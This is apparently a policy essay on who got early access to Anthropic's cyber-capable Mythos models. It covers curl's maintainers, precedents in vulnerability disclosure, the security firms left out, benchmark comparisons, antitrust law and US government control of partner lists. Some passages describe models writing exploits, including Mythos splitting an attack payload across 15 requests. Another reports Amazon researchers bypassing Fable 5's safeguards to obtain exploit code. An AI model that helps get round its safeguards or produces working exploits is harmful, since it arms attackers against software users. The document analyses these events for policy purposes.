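Aisle, the security company, comes closest to what he describes. In September it reported 160 ordinary bugs to curl, many with patches, and the team could work through them in any order. Joshua Rogers, who works there, had become the fourth most frequent author of changes to curl this year. Aisle sells this kind of service and gains publicity from curl, but the maintainers still got the fixes.

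AI can write some of these patches itself. In tests described by the Internet Governance Project, about 20% of the patches from even the best set-up passed every automated check but were still wrong. For example, a patch might enlarge an overflowing memory area without fixing the faulty calculation that caused the overflow. People who know the code have to catch such errors, and for curl those are the same six people. According to TNW (2026), Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security is aimed at the real bottleneck. But the fund's credits can pay only for more scans and draft patches, not for maintainers' working hours.

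Even a fix that exists may never reach the people who need it. The IT staff of a large US power company asked Stenberg to update a copy of curl's library that their scanner had flagged as vulnerable. He couldn't, because another application had installed it and only that application's maker could safely replace it. A model that found every flaw in curl wouldn't have helped the company, which first had to find out which application had installed the library.

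### Meltdown and Spectre

The computer industry argued about early access to dangerous knowledge long before these models existed. In June 2017 Google's researchers told Intel, AMD and Arm about design flaws in their processors, later named Meltdown and Spectre. The flaws let a program read memory that should have been off limits, so one customer on a cloud provider's shared machines might have read another's data.

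The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018 and meanwhile told those they thought they needed for the repairs, including Microsoft, Amazon and some Linux developers. Outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux and began to guess the reason, so the companies moved publication up to 3 January.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which run the largest clouds, had months to protect them. Smaller providers had to start that week, and several, including Scaleway and Packet, shared what they knew in a chat channel. The volunteers behind the FreeBSD operating system heard in late December. OpenBSD's volunteers learned when the public did, and their leader, Theo de Raadt, called the process selective disclosure.

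As with Glasswing, the insiders had picked the organisations whose repairs would reach the most people. This worked fairly well for customers of the big firms. It failed the smaller clouds because no insider could do their share of the work for them, such as testing the patches and restarting thousands of machines. These smaller firms also competed directly with companies that had known for months.

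Some of the case for secrecy comes from OpenBSD's own conduct. Earlier in 2017 its developers had quietly published a fix for KRACK, a flaw in Wi-Fi encryption, weeks before the agreed date. The researcher who found the flaw had reluctantly agreed to this, but he later regretted it because anyone studying the fix could have worked out the attack. He said he would tell OpenBSD about flaws later in future. OpenBSD at least got a reason that was based on something it had done and that it could answer, while the smaller cloud providers never got one.

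### The linux-distros list

The linux-distros mailing list has published rules for the same problem. Its members maintain distributions, complete operating systems built around Linux, and hear about serious flaws before the public does so they can prepare updates. Openwall, the security project that hosts the list, also runs a slightly wider version that includes some non-Linux systems. Stenberg said curl would warn that wider list, along with its paying support customers, before revealing the HIGH flaw in October.

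Openwall's membership criteria do not include size or revenue. Among other requirements, a distribution must have users outside its own organisation, a public record of fixing security problems promptly for at least a year, and someone known to the community who will vouch for it. Distributions apply on a public mailing list, where anyone can object. Members have included volunteer projects such as Debian and Slackware as well as Red Hat and Amazon. Members must help with the private list's work and can normally keep a flaw secret for no more than 14 days.

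The short limit keeps the privilege small, but it may now give attackers too much time. Elektroniktidningen reported in April that several people with AI tools were reporting flaws within hours of a new release, so a maintainer has to assume that others, including criminals, have found the same ones.

An AI developer couldn't copy the list exactly, because a member who leaks exposes only the flaws under discussion, whereas a thief could use a stolen account with a strong model to find new ones until somebody noticed. Attackers can also fake a track record. One spent more than two years earning trust as a helpful volunteer on XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, before planting a backdoor in it in 2024. A developer would still need to monitor the people it admitted.

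But the list's criteria suit volunteers far better than requirements for company registration numbers and client references do. Eggert couldn't supply a client reference for the time zone database, but he could easily show years of prompt corrections and find someone to vouch for him.

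## Security companies and independent researchers outside the programmes

Stenberg mainly needed people to fix flaws. Companies and freelancers outside the programmes who find flaws for a living didn't have Mythos Preview, while some of their competitors did. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both Glasswing launch partners, sell security products. So do Google and Microsoft, which also build AI models that compete with Anthropic's.

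### What partners could do that outsiders couldn't

A twelve-person start-up that tests other companies' software might compete with a larger firm that is a Glasswing partner. The partner can begin by repairing its own products. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, against its usual 5 to 10 a month. Few people would object to such repairs, since a flaw in a firewall endangers everyone behind it, but they also make the firewall easier to sell.

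The rival also learns how such a model attacks. Rapid7, a security company that got access in June, describes its use of Mythos Preview as "internal and practitioner-led". Woolwine (2026), in *Rapid7 Gains Access To Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, lists uses that include checking whether flaws can be exploited and researching how to detect attacks. A Rapid7 engineer could watch the model break into a test network, write a rule that detects the same technique, and add that rule to the product, even though no customer ever uses the model. Limiting a company that sells defence to defensive use therefore does little to restrict it commercially.

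Partners also gained practical knowledge, such as which prompts work and how to sort the results, but it didn't stay private for long. In May Anthropic began offering the tools it had built with partners to qualifying customers' security teams, and Cisco published a blueprint for building a system like its own.

Access is also useful in marketing, as Rapid7's public announcement shows. In *The 10 Consequences Nobody’s Writing About Yet*, analysts at the research firm Forrester called Anthropic "the most important partner for every security company" and expected vendors with formal partnerships to gain leverage over those without.

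The same concern applies outside the security industry. Madhavi Singh points out in ProMarket, published by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that Google could secure its browser while companies with competing products had to wait. If Anthropic later released the model to everyone, those rivals would be more exposed than Google.

Many freelance researchers earn money from bug bounties, which normally go to whoever reports a flaw first. Internet Governance Project's *AI Project Glasswing and the Changing Institutional Economics of Bugs* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures that the run that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD cost under $50, and that the model turned a known Linux flaw into a working attack in less than a day for under $2,000. A skilled person might need days or weeks to build such an attack. A partner that can search its own code this cheaply will find many flaws before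 a freelancer does, and pay no bounty for them.

Bounties would probably have fallen even if Anthropic had released the model to everybody in April, because thousands of freelancers would have been looking for the same flaws with the same tool. But the restriction kept freelancers from switching to the new method while the old one was becoming less profitable.

An unsigned commentary on the site IntentMesh argues that Anthropic treated outsiders unfairly by selecting for "institutional affiliation" rather than trustworthiness. A first-year engineer at a large cloud company could use the model, while an independent researcher could not. The commentary accepts that this might be right for the first few months, but raises the concern that such arrangements tend to become permanent.

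### Did any customers move?

Customers who buy penetration tests and code scanners are the most likely to move, because these products are closest to what the model does. Forrester's analysts said a penetration test usually costs $20,000 to $120,000. They expected firms that kept charging mainly for finding flaws to lose revenue, and thought advice on repairs would hold its value better.

Clayton Petty, who invests in cybersecurity companies at Gradient Ventures, made a similar prediction a few weeks before Glasswing. He told Newcomer, for its article *Venture Investors See Big Promise in AI-Native Cybersecurity Startups*, that code-testing products faced direct competition from Anthropic because the company had just released its own code scanner. CrowdStrike's shares had fallen by more than 10% in the days after that release, though they mostly recovered. So investors were worried about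 competition from Anthropic before it had any partners. A small scanning company has to compete with Anthropic and its partners, and it may also be buying its models from Anthropic.

There is little evidence that customers moved. Axios' *Cybersecurity's new race* (2026), published two weeks before the Glasswing launch, reported that some customers were shifting part of their spending to smaller vendors that specialised in AI, the opposite of what the complaint predicts. Nobody seems to have published figures since then showing that customers left an excluded firm for a partner because of the partner's access.

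Chris Wallis runs Intruder, an excluded firm with 60 employees and more than 3,000 customers that helps businesses find weaknesses attackers could reach. In an interview with the technology news site 150sec, he didn't complain about being left out. He said he had moved much of the company's product plan towards AI after the first reliable AI-written vulnerability reports appeared around March, and that "it's time for us to go all in on it". Wallis has customers to reassure, so his confidence is weak evidence that the exclusion did no harm.

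Being a start-up didn't rule a company out either. XBOW, which sells automated penetration tests, got to try Mythos Preview. But investors were ready to value XBOW at about $1 billion, so its access is weak evidence that a firm with twelve employees could get in too.

CrowdStrike's chief business officer, Daniel Bernard, argued in August that vendors and their partners had to meet the threat together (Alspach, 2026, *CrowdStrike's Daniel Bernard*). That is an easy position for a company already in the programme to take.

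### Aisle's test

How much exclusion disadvantaged outsiders depends on how much better Mythos Preview was than the models they could buy. The security company Aisle argued that the difference was small for finding flaws. Its founder and chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, published a test within two days of the Glasswing launch.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes testing eight cheap models, most of them open-weight, on flaws that Anthropic had showcased. For each flaw, the models received the isolated function (a self-contained piece of code) that contained it, some background on the code and a single request, but no tools. All eight found a flaw in FreeBSD, where the system copies data from the network into a fixed space without properly checking its length. One of those models cost $0.11 per million tokens, a tiny fraction of Mythos Preview's price.

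The OpenBSD flaw was much harder for the models. The system compares two counters incorrectly when they are about two billion apart, so a carefully chosen value can pass two checks that should never both succeed. GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole flaw, and Kimi K2 explained part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, called the OpenBSD code "robust". Fort concluded that no single model is best at security work, and that a company's advantage comes from the system it builds around its models.

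The main objection is that Aisle had already done the hardest part by choosing the code. Operating systems contain many thousands of functions, and the models only had to look at one. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by a writer with a background in penetration testing, the prompt for the OpenBSD flaw even asked the models to consider how the comparison behaves when the counters wrap around.

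Semgrep, which sells code scanners, measured how much this help mattered. For *Needles and haystacks* (2026), it gave five models the whole file containing each flaw, then just the function, with eight attempts each time. The table compares Aisle's results with Semgrep's for two of the best-known models.

| Test | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Aisle: function, context and hints | All 8 models found it | 1 of 8 models explained it fully |
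| Semgrep: function only | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found it in all 8 attempts | Opus 4.6 explained it fully once, GPT-5.4 never |
| Semgrep: whole file | Opus 4.6 named the right function 7 times, but only after a wrong one; GPT-5.4 partly explained the flaw twice | Opus 4.6 missed it every time; GPT-5.4 mentioned the function twice, as a secondary finding |

Fort had acknowledged that his results were an upper limit on what the models could do in an unaided search. He answers the objection by arguing that a good system narrows the search before the model sees any code, as both Aisle's and Anthropic's do. Semgrep's results partly support him, since they improved when conventional tools first picked out suspicious code. An outsider could therefore do much of the same work with public models if it could build a system to narrow the search. Aisle had spent a year building its system, and a freelancer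 starting in April would have found it much harder to build one.

Another objection is that small models raise false alarms. Chase Brower, a reader, gave one of them the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran the original and repaired versions through several models three times each. Every model found the flaw in the original, but only GPT-OSS-120b recognised the repaired code as safe every time, and three never did.

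If a scanner checked 10,000 functions, ten of which had flaws, and wrongly flagged one in five of the others, staff would get almost 2,000 false alarms along with the ten real flaws. Fort accepts that the system around the model has to catch these errors.

Finding a flaw is also different from proving that an attacker can use it. Anthropic's attack on FreeBSD needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw let through only about 304 at a time. Mythos Preview solved this by splitting the instructions across 15 requests. When Aisle's researchers described the problem to their models, none suggested that solution, though several proposed others that Aisle didn't test. Fort concedes that Mythos "genuinely separates" from the other models at this kind of step, but thinks the step matters less for defence.

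He is probably right about a company that wants to clean up its own code, but less so about the excluded security firms. A penetration tester's customers pay for proof that somebody could get in. A working exploit also helps sort real flaws from false alarms, a task the smaller models were weak at in Aisle's test.

### Evidence from real software

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports that the company used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to reproduce Anthropic's FreeBSD and OpenBSD findings and a third in Botan, a cryptography library, though it called its results mixed overall. According to Claw Times, Ben Harris, chief executive of the security company watchTowr, told CNBC that people were using "clever orchestration of public models to get very, very similar results".

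Finding a flaw that is already public is much easier than finding a new one, so Aisle's work on curl is better evidence than its original test. After the curl team had fixed what the May scan with Mythos found, Aisle found six more vulnerabilities, which the team confirmed. The LessWrong essay objected that Aisle had been scanning curl for months, while Mythos had roughly one attempt. Fort replied in the comments that Aisle found its six by scanning the code after the fixes. That is a fair reply about the timing, but months of experience with the same code must have helped Aisle.

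Semgrep later tested Mythos inside Anthropic's Claude Security on a common type of website flaw that lets a user open somebody else's records by changing an identifier in a request. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranks Mythos 15th of 17 by the share of known flaws it found. An open-weight model that cost $4.29 per run found more of the flaws and raised fewer false alarms. Semgrep warns that it scored Mythos by a different method from the others, and that Claude Security looks for many kinds of flaw at once.

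Most of these sources have a commercial interest in their claims. Aisle benefits if customers believe that the system matters more than the model, and Semgrep benefits if customers doubt Anthropic's scanner. Schneier cited Aisle's findings when he played down Mythos, and according to the LessWrong essay, he apparently advises Aisle.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has less of a stake. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, mostly of the ability to write exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

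Epoch AI found the evidence on discovering flaws much less clear. Serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic's credits also paid for much of the search, and partners might have found many of these flaws with older models on the same budget. Excluded companies got neither the model nor the credits, and the lack of credits may have hurt code-scanning businesses more.

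According to the LessWrong essay, XBOW found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in penetration testing when it worked from source code, but thought the much cheaper GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most purposes.

### How long the head start lasted

On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would catch up in 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI arguably had a comparable model already. In AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5, published on 30 April, the model averaged 71.4% on the hardest set of individual security tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 48.6% for Opus 4.7 (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). GPT-5.5 also became the second model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out the day the evaluation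 came out that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already on general sale.

This makes the head start look shorter than it was. AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, and Glasswing partners received a considerably stronger one. Only the newer version, which AISI tested later, completed both of the institute's simulated attacks. On ExploitBench, a test built from 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, Mythos Preview gained full control in 16 to 18 cases and GPT-5.5 in one or two. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend and roughly four months behind Mythos Preview.

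OpenAI had clearly caught up with Mythos Preview by 3 September, when it released GPT-6 Astra, which has now completed a harder network than either of the two that Mythos Preview completed. But AISI tests models with their safeguards off, so its results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. An excluded company is more affected by when it could use a comparable model.

| Date (2026) | What became available | Days after the Glasswing launch |
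|---|---|---|
| 30 April | GPT-5.5 already on general sale when AISI published its results | 23 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 released to everyone, with security work blocked | 63 |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber for companies approved for Daybreak Red | 125 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra on general sale, with safeguards | 149 |
| 6 October | Applications open for Mythos-class models | 182 |

The head start lasted about three weeks for general hacking tasks, and four to six months for a company that needed to write exploits for clients. A penetration tester could probably do without Mythos for three weeks, but a good part of annual contracts come up for renewal within half a year. Partners' use of the model before the launch adds several weeks to each figure.

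It is harder to say when open-weight models reach the level of Mythos Preview. David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, predicted in April that China would have its own version in five or six months and that an open-source version would follow "within a year or two". If open-weight models lag by four to six months, as Haigh estimates, one would have matched Mythos Preview between August and October. Ee and Kraprayoon's estimate of eight months would put the match this week. These dates rest on estimated lags, and the published comparisons of open-weight models with Mythos, such as Aisle's and Semgrep's, cover narrower tasks than AISI's simulated attacks.

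OpenAI therefore moved faster than Anthropic predicted, but the prediction was about "many" companies, and the period it covers began only on 2 December. Anthropic also warned that others might release such models without safeguards, which OpenAI has not done.

### Was safety the real reason?

Some critics doubt that Anthropic restricted the model for the reason it gave. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen asked whether Anthropic was really worried about security or simply lacked the computing power for a general release (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*, 13 April 2026). Andreessen has an interest in the answer because his firm has invested in OpenAI, but the question was reasonable, since Anthropic had been having frequent outages and was limiting use at busy times.

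Other people thought the launch was about publicity. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, the security writer Schneier called it "very much a PR play" that had worked, because reporters were repeating Anthropic's claims uncritically. He agreed in the same post, though, that the models were getting better at attacks and that people who were panicking had identified a real problem. Singh likened the launch to OpenAI's unfulfilled warnings about GPT-2.

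Anthropic's answer to the accusation is that it acted purely for safety, according to Lee (2026) in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*. In early May, Lee thought the accusation was growing louder, partly because outside analysts had questioned how far ahead Mythos was. Two weeks later, Anthropic again cited the lack of strong enough safeguards as its reason.

Anthropic probably did believe that this capability was dangerous, because it blocked security work in Fable 5, which it released in June. A company that was only short of computing power would have had little reason to do this, since security requests are a small part of overall use and the blocks annoyed paying customers. Anthropic could still have been short of computing power in April and added capacity before the June release.

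The publicity theory is harder to test, because a company that sincerely restricted a dangerous model would get the same headlines as one that wanted attention. Both motives may have been present. To an excluded company, the motive matters less than whether the restriction was justified, and Epoch AI's results on exploits suggest that it had a real basis.

### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, treats a company acting alone much more leniently than companies that agree to act together. A company acting alone can break the Act's rules on monopolies only if it has a monopoly or is close to getting one.

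Otherwise, an AI company can normally choose its customers. In *Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court upheld a manufacturer's right to refuse to sell to dealers who cut its prices, as long as it wasn't trying to create or keep a monopoly. In *Trinko* (2004), the court rejected a claim that the telephone company Verizon had broken the Sherman Act by giving rivals poor service on its network. The judges worried that forcing a company to share what it had built would discourage investment and leave courts to set prices and terms.

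The narrow exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then ended the arrangement and refused to sell its rival tickets even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company because it seemed willing to lose money to hurt a smaller competitor. The exception still applies. *Antitrust for the AI Era* (Kanter, 2026), a set of slides by the former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, highlights a 2020 appeals court decision that rejected Comcast's argument that *Trinko* had ended such claims.

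An excluded start-up would have trouble using this exception against Anthropic. It would have to show that Anthropic had monopoly power, even though GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests within weeks. Anthropic also hadn't withdrawn anything from the excluded companies, which had never had Mythos and could still buy its other models. And Anthropic gave its best model to Google and Microsoft from the start, which suggests it wasn't trying to crush its competitors.

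The start-up's strongest evidence comes from the autumn. Anthropic's own scanner ran on Mythos 5 from August, while most competing scanners had no access to the model until applications opened in October. That looks a little more like the ski company's conduct. But Anthropic had a security reason for offering finished results before direct access, and it invited some security companies to build on the model during the same period.

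If Anthropic had restricted access because computing power was scarce, its legal position would probably be no worse, because a seller that can't serve everyone has an ordinary reason to limit its customers. A restriction that was only for show would be harder to defend.

### Was Glasswing an agreement among rivals?

Singh argues that Glasswing was clearly a joint action, that its members shared technical information in private, and that its exclusion of others risked being treated as an illegal collective refusal to deal. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts can condemn some boycotts by competitors without examining their effects in detail. Glasswing included CrowdStrike but not smaller security firms.

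The antitrust argument depends largely on who chose the partners. In *Associated Press* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled against a news cooperative whose rules let members make it difficult for their own competitors to join. Glasswing would closely resemble that case if CrowdStrike had been able to keep a competing start-up out. But Anthropic says it chose the partners itself, and there is no public evidence that they had a vote. If a seller separately picks fifty customers, those customers are not engaging in a boycott, even if some of them are pleased with the result. Courts would then weigh the programme's benefits against its harms, and thousands of repaired flaws would count heavily as a benefit.

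Information sharing is a more realistic concern. Competing partners were exchanging "best practices", and Singh warns that such exchanges can align competitors' behaviour or produce standards that newcomers struggle to meet. Anthropic reduced this problem in May by telling partners they could share findings with outsiders. The programme's growth and the October applications reduced it further, since Singh was writing about a closed group of about 40 companies.

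Singh proposes a modest remedy. Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it would challenge a planned collaboration. The letter can set out limits on what members share, how long exclusivity lasts and what they may use the model for. It doesn't prevent later enforcement, but makes it much less likely. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department quickly issued several such letters so that medical suppliers could cooperate. A request in April would have answered some of the complaints about Glasswing without shortening the head start much.

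European Union law is somewhat stricter with powerful companies. A dominant firm has a special responsibility not to harm competition. It can break the law by refusing to supply something its rivals can't do without, if the refusal would eliminate effective competition and has no objective justification. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's highest court relaxed this test for platforms a company had built for others to use, but accepted that a threat to the platform's security could justify a refusal. It is doubtful that Anthropic is dominant, given how soon OpenAI had a comparable model, but even if it were, it would have a recognised defence. The EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements would raise much the same question as US law, about whether the partners took part in excluding others.

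No competition authority appears to have acted against Glasswing or OpenAI's programme, and no court appears to have ruled on an antitrust claim about access to Mythos. The best-known lawsuit over lost access is against the US government. Legion, a legal technology start-up, sued after the June directive cut off Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic isn't a defendant, according to TechSpot's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*.

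## The US government's part in choosing partners

The directive behind Legion's lawsuit came ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to choose their trusted partners together with federal officials. Before the order, Anthropic and OpenAI had mostly made those choices alone. By the end of June 2026, both companies were clearing the first customers for their newest models with federal officials.

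### Section 3, clause by clause

Some officials had considered a stronger measure. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, floated a licence for AI models like the approval that new medicines need, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. Trump was due to sign a voluntary scheme on 21 May in front of the heads of leading AI and security companies, but the White House called off the signing at the last minute, partly because technology executives objected. The version he signed on 2 June cut the time officials get with a new model from 90 days to 30.

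In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the official text, section 3 has three subsections.

Under subsection (a), agencies must develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

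Under subsection (b), agencies must design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether a model it is building is likely to be covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to select the partners who will get early access.

The 30 days run before the release to partners, although news reports often describe them as running before the public release. If a developer finishes a model on 1 March and uses the whole period, officials have it until 31 March and partners then start work. Everyone else waits until the developer is ready for general release, and the order does not limit how long that can take.

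Under Trump's order, the purposes of the partners' early access are to promote secure innovation and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A chip designer might qualify under the first and a rural water utility under the second, but the order has no rule for ranking them. It also doesn't specify who prevails if the developer and the officials disagree, or whether a company can ask to join.

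Under subsection (c), section 3 does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for releasing AI models. This gives developers only limited protection, because officials keep whatever powers they have under other laws, including export laws. Under a general clause near the end, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a firm that officials leave out can't sue them for ignoring the order.

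Based on the text, CSIS reasonably doubted that any of this would change much in practice, since the largest developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examine their models before release. But within two weeks, the Commerce Department had used its export powers to stop a release.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, three days after it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The ban could apply inside the country because US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

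According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about the research on the day of the directive, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*.

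The finding looks minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had good reason to play the problem down, but Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him as saying that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the action. At least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics also wrote to the administration with their concerns.

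Officials may have been worried about more than one report. The administration feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern would misuse the models, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). That fear would explain why the ban covered only foreigners, but not why it included allied defenders whom Anthropic had already vetted.

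There is no sign that Jassy asked for a ban, and Amazon lost access to the models along with everyone else. But the episode shows how much a company's size affects who hears its warnings. A researcher at a ten-person security firm who found the same bypass would probably have reported it to Anthropic and waited for a reply. Jassy could take it to the White House, and the government acted the same day.

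### The approved customers

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". A source told Reuters that the list had more than 100 companies and institutions, including many Fortune 500 companies. These partners no longer needed an export licence for their foreign employees, but companies that weren't on the list still did.

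*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing earlier that month. Reuters' source said many of the approved companies were Glasswing members, and all of them were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The simplest explanation is that officials started from Anthropic's list and removed the foreign members. If so, Anthropic's earlier choices largely determined which firms were approved, and an American firm that Anthropic had passed over in April had little chance in June.

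The government had now brought back Mythos, the more dangerous model, and left the safer Fable switched off. This makes some sense if officials cared mostly about who the users were, because they could read a list of Mythos users but not of Fable users. Small firms were hurt most because Fable was the model they could buy.

On the same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. It had shown the government its plans, and officials asked it to begin with a few partners. There were about 20, and OpenAI didn't name them. The company writes in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had "shared" these partners' participation with the government. O'Brien and Bloomberg's reporters describe them as customers the government had approved, which is a stronger claim.

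OpenAI's own case for a narrow release was fairly modest. It rated Sol below the "Critical" level on its scale of cyber risk and thought the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. But it found Sol competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the test built from flaws in Chrome, and it wanted stronger safeguards and a phased release because tests can't capture every use. The restrictions also applied to Luna, which costs a fifth as much as Sol, so a start-up that wanted a cheap model for ordinary coding had to wait because of what Sol might do.

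### What ended on 30 June

Lutnick lifted the export controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for government testing and research. It had also trained a new filter that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases.

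Ordinary customers bore part of the burden of this settlement. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Companies with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, would have noticed the change less.

The government also kept its influence over the partner list after the controls ended. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials on extending Mythos 5 to the other American and foreign members of Glasswing. The Commerce Department can withdraw access again when it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. Developers will probably take that power into account when the same officials make informal requests.

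### Gold Eagle

The White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, about two weeks after the order's deadline. A senior official told reporters that it was meant to keep companies from wasting effort scanning for the same flaws, to confirm the flaws they found, and to have engineers from industry and government decide which to fix first. The White House would not name the participating companies, according to CNN's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026).

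Three days later, CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would do much more. According to its sources, the White House would decide which companies could use new AI models, and Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit approval for their lists of partners. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* treats this as a lasting transfer of power to the government, made without legislation or a regulatory agency.

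A White House official denied that the government approved AI releases and said companies took part voluntarily. "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies," the official said, as quoted by Quartz.

The order's text supports the White House's account. Lawyers at K&L Gates explain that Gold Eagle carries out section 2(d), on flaws and patches, and leaves the separate process in section 3 unchanged. Section 3 covers partner selection. But the same three departments (Treasury, War and Homeland Security) run both, so CNBC's sources may have confused the two, or officials may have planned to use one office for both jobs.

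The denial is harder to reconcile with what had just happened. OpenAI had limited a release at the government's request only three weeks before, and Anthropic had needed a letter from Lutnick to restore Mythos 5. When Anthropic opened applications in October, it kept the decision for its two lower tiers and reviewed only the highest tier jointly with the government. So the government doesn't approve every partner, as CNBC's sources had expected it would, but the companies don't make every decision alone.

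### A list without published rules

In September, companies were competing for places in a federal "trusted partner" programme that gave members the most advanced models before their public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* says membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but nobody outside the administration could explain how to join.

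This is worse for a small firm than Glasswing was in the spring. Anthropic didn't take applications from companies then, but it published its criterion, the reach of a partner's code. A company that makes billing software for 60 water utilities could see from this that it was too small. It can't tell whether the federal list excludes it because it is too small, in the wrong industry or unknown to the right official. A larger competitor doesn't know the rules either, but it can pay someone in Washington to find out.

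Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.1, initially went only to a set of US organisations, and the company said it was working with the government to add others in the US and abroad. The White House also asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give their newest models to the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed by Mint. A senior official said the policy for every new frontier model was to secure American systems before partners abroad got access.

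Anthropic didn't give the institute Mythos 5.1. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the strongest models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The institute published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, so the restriction has evidently eased since, at least for OpenAI's models. It is unclear whether the White House withdrew the request or had just finished its own tests.

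Private European companies had little reason to expect access, since even a government institute that developers had trusted with unreleased models could lose it.

### How partners are chosen now

At the beginning of December there are several routes to a strong cyber model, and the government's part varies between them.

| Route | Who decides | Published standard | How to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
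| Anthropic: Defense Access and Red Team Access | Anthropic | Detailed requirements | Application |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Anthropic, with the US government | Authority to test critical systems and a need that the lower tiers can't meet | Application |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue and Red | OpenAI | Broad factors, such as identity and intended use | Application |
| Early access to covered models before release | Developers and the US government | None | No known public route |

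Most small firms need only the routes where a company decides who gets access, and these have the clearest rules. The government has the most influence over the earliest access and the least restricted models, where the rules are hardest to find. Officials and large technology companies discussed a review framework for new models on 4 August (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*), but officials have not published it.

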